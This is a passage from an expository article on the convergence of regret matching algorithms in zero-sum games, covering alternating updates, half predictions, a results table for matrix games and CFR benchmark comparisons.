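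To fix this, Zhang and colleagues subtract a suitable constant from every entry of the prediction, so that the prediction leaves the length of the positive part unchanged and the update that follows can only increase that length. They also take the prediction from an extra evaluation of the game in each round. The average strategies then have a gap of order 1/n, and the strategies in at least one of the first n rounds have a gap of order 1/√n. The algorithm needs no step size, but the constants in these bounds depend on the game. For games with several decision points per player, the proof requires an equilibrium in which both players' own choices reach every decision point with positive probability.

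### Alternating updates and open questions

Most practical programs let the players update in turn, because this usually converges faster. It also breaks the equation between regret and the gap, since the two players then measure their regrets against different pairs of strategies. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, give the corrected version when the row player moves first:

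row player's regret + column player's regret = n × gap − Σ x_t · A(y_t − y_{t−1}).

The last sum can have either sign, so low regret for both players does not by itself imply a small gap. In 2019, Burch and others proved a gap of order 1/√n for alternating regret matching plus. Nguyen and colleagues report that no general guarantee exists for alternating predictive regret matching plus, even in ordinary matrix games. This algorithm produced many of the best benchmark results and is the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first program to play Fog of War chess at a superhuman level.

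They obtain a guarantee by halving the prediction to v_t = ½r_{t−1}. If the regret vector repeats, the formula for the change in the sum of squares now gives 0 instead of −‖r‖². The length of Q can still fall, but ‖Q_t‖² − ½‖Q_t − Q_{t−1}‖² never does, which is enough for the proof. No other fixed multiple of r_{t−1} satisfies the proof's condition for every sequence of payoffs. Self-play with other multiples might still converge, because it may never produce the sequences on which the condition fails.

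The order of updates can determine whether the current strategies converge. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a variant of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth, inferior action. With half predictions and alternating updates, the players converge to the equilibrium, but with simultaneous updates, the gap between their current strategies eventually stays near or above 0.58.

The next table lists the results for matrix games as of November 2026. "Constant length" is the repair by Zhang and colleagues without the extra evaluation. Sullins and Kash proved the results for its simultaneous version in 2026.

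| Prediction | Updates | Gap of the average strategies | Current strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Simultaneous | Order 1/√n | Appear not to converge in a 3 × 3 game |
| Full | Alternating | No general guarantee | Appear to converge in the same game |
| Half | Simultaneous | Order 1/√n | Fail to converge in a 4 × 4 game |
| Half | Alternating | Order 1/n | Converge to one equilibrium |
| Constant length | Simultaneous | Order 1/n | Approach the set of equilibria |
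| Constant length | Alternating | Order 1/n | Converge to one equilibrium |

Nguyen and colleagues also compared half and full predictions inside CFR on 15 games, with alternating updates and three exploitability targets. At least one of the two methods reached the target in 33 cases. Half predictions needed fewer rounds in 20 of them, more in 6 and about the same number in 7. In one pursuit-evasion game, full predictions took 66 times as many rounds as half predictions to reach an exploitability of 10⁻⁶. In a battleship game, half predictions took 1.7 to 2.8 times as many rounds as full predictions. A discounted variant was still the fastest on three subgames of no-limit hold'em. The convergence theorems for half predictions cover matrix games, not the CFR versions in these experiments.

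In many benchmarks, the gap of the current strategies shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, which is much faster than 1/n. Zhang and colleagues list this as unexplained.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret leads only to coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over combinations of actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) studies whether regret matching and its variants reach Nash equilibria in potential games, where a single function gives the change in any player's payoff when that player switches actions. The convergence proofs for zero-sum games do not carry over, because they rely on the two players' payoffs summing to zero.
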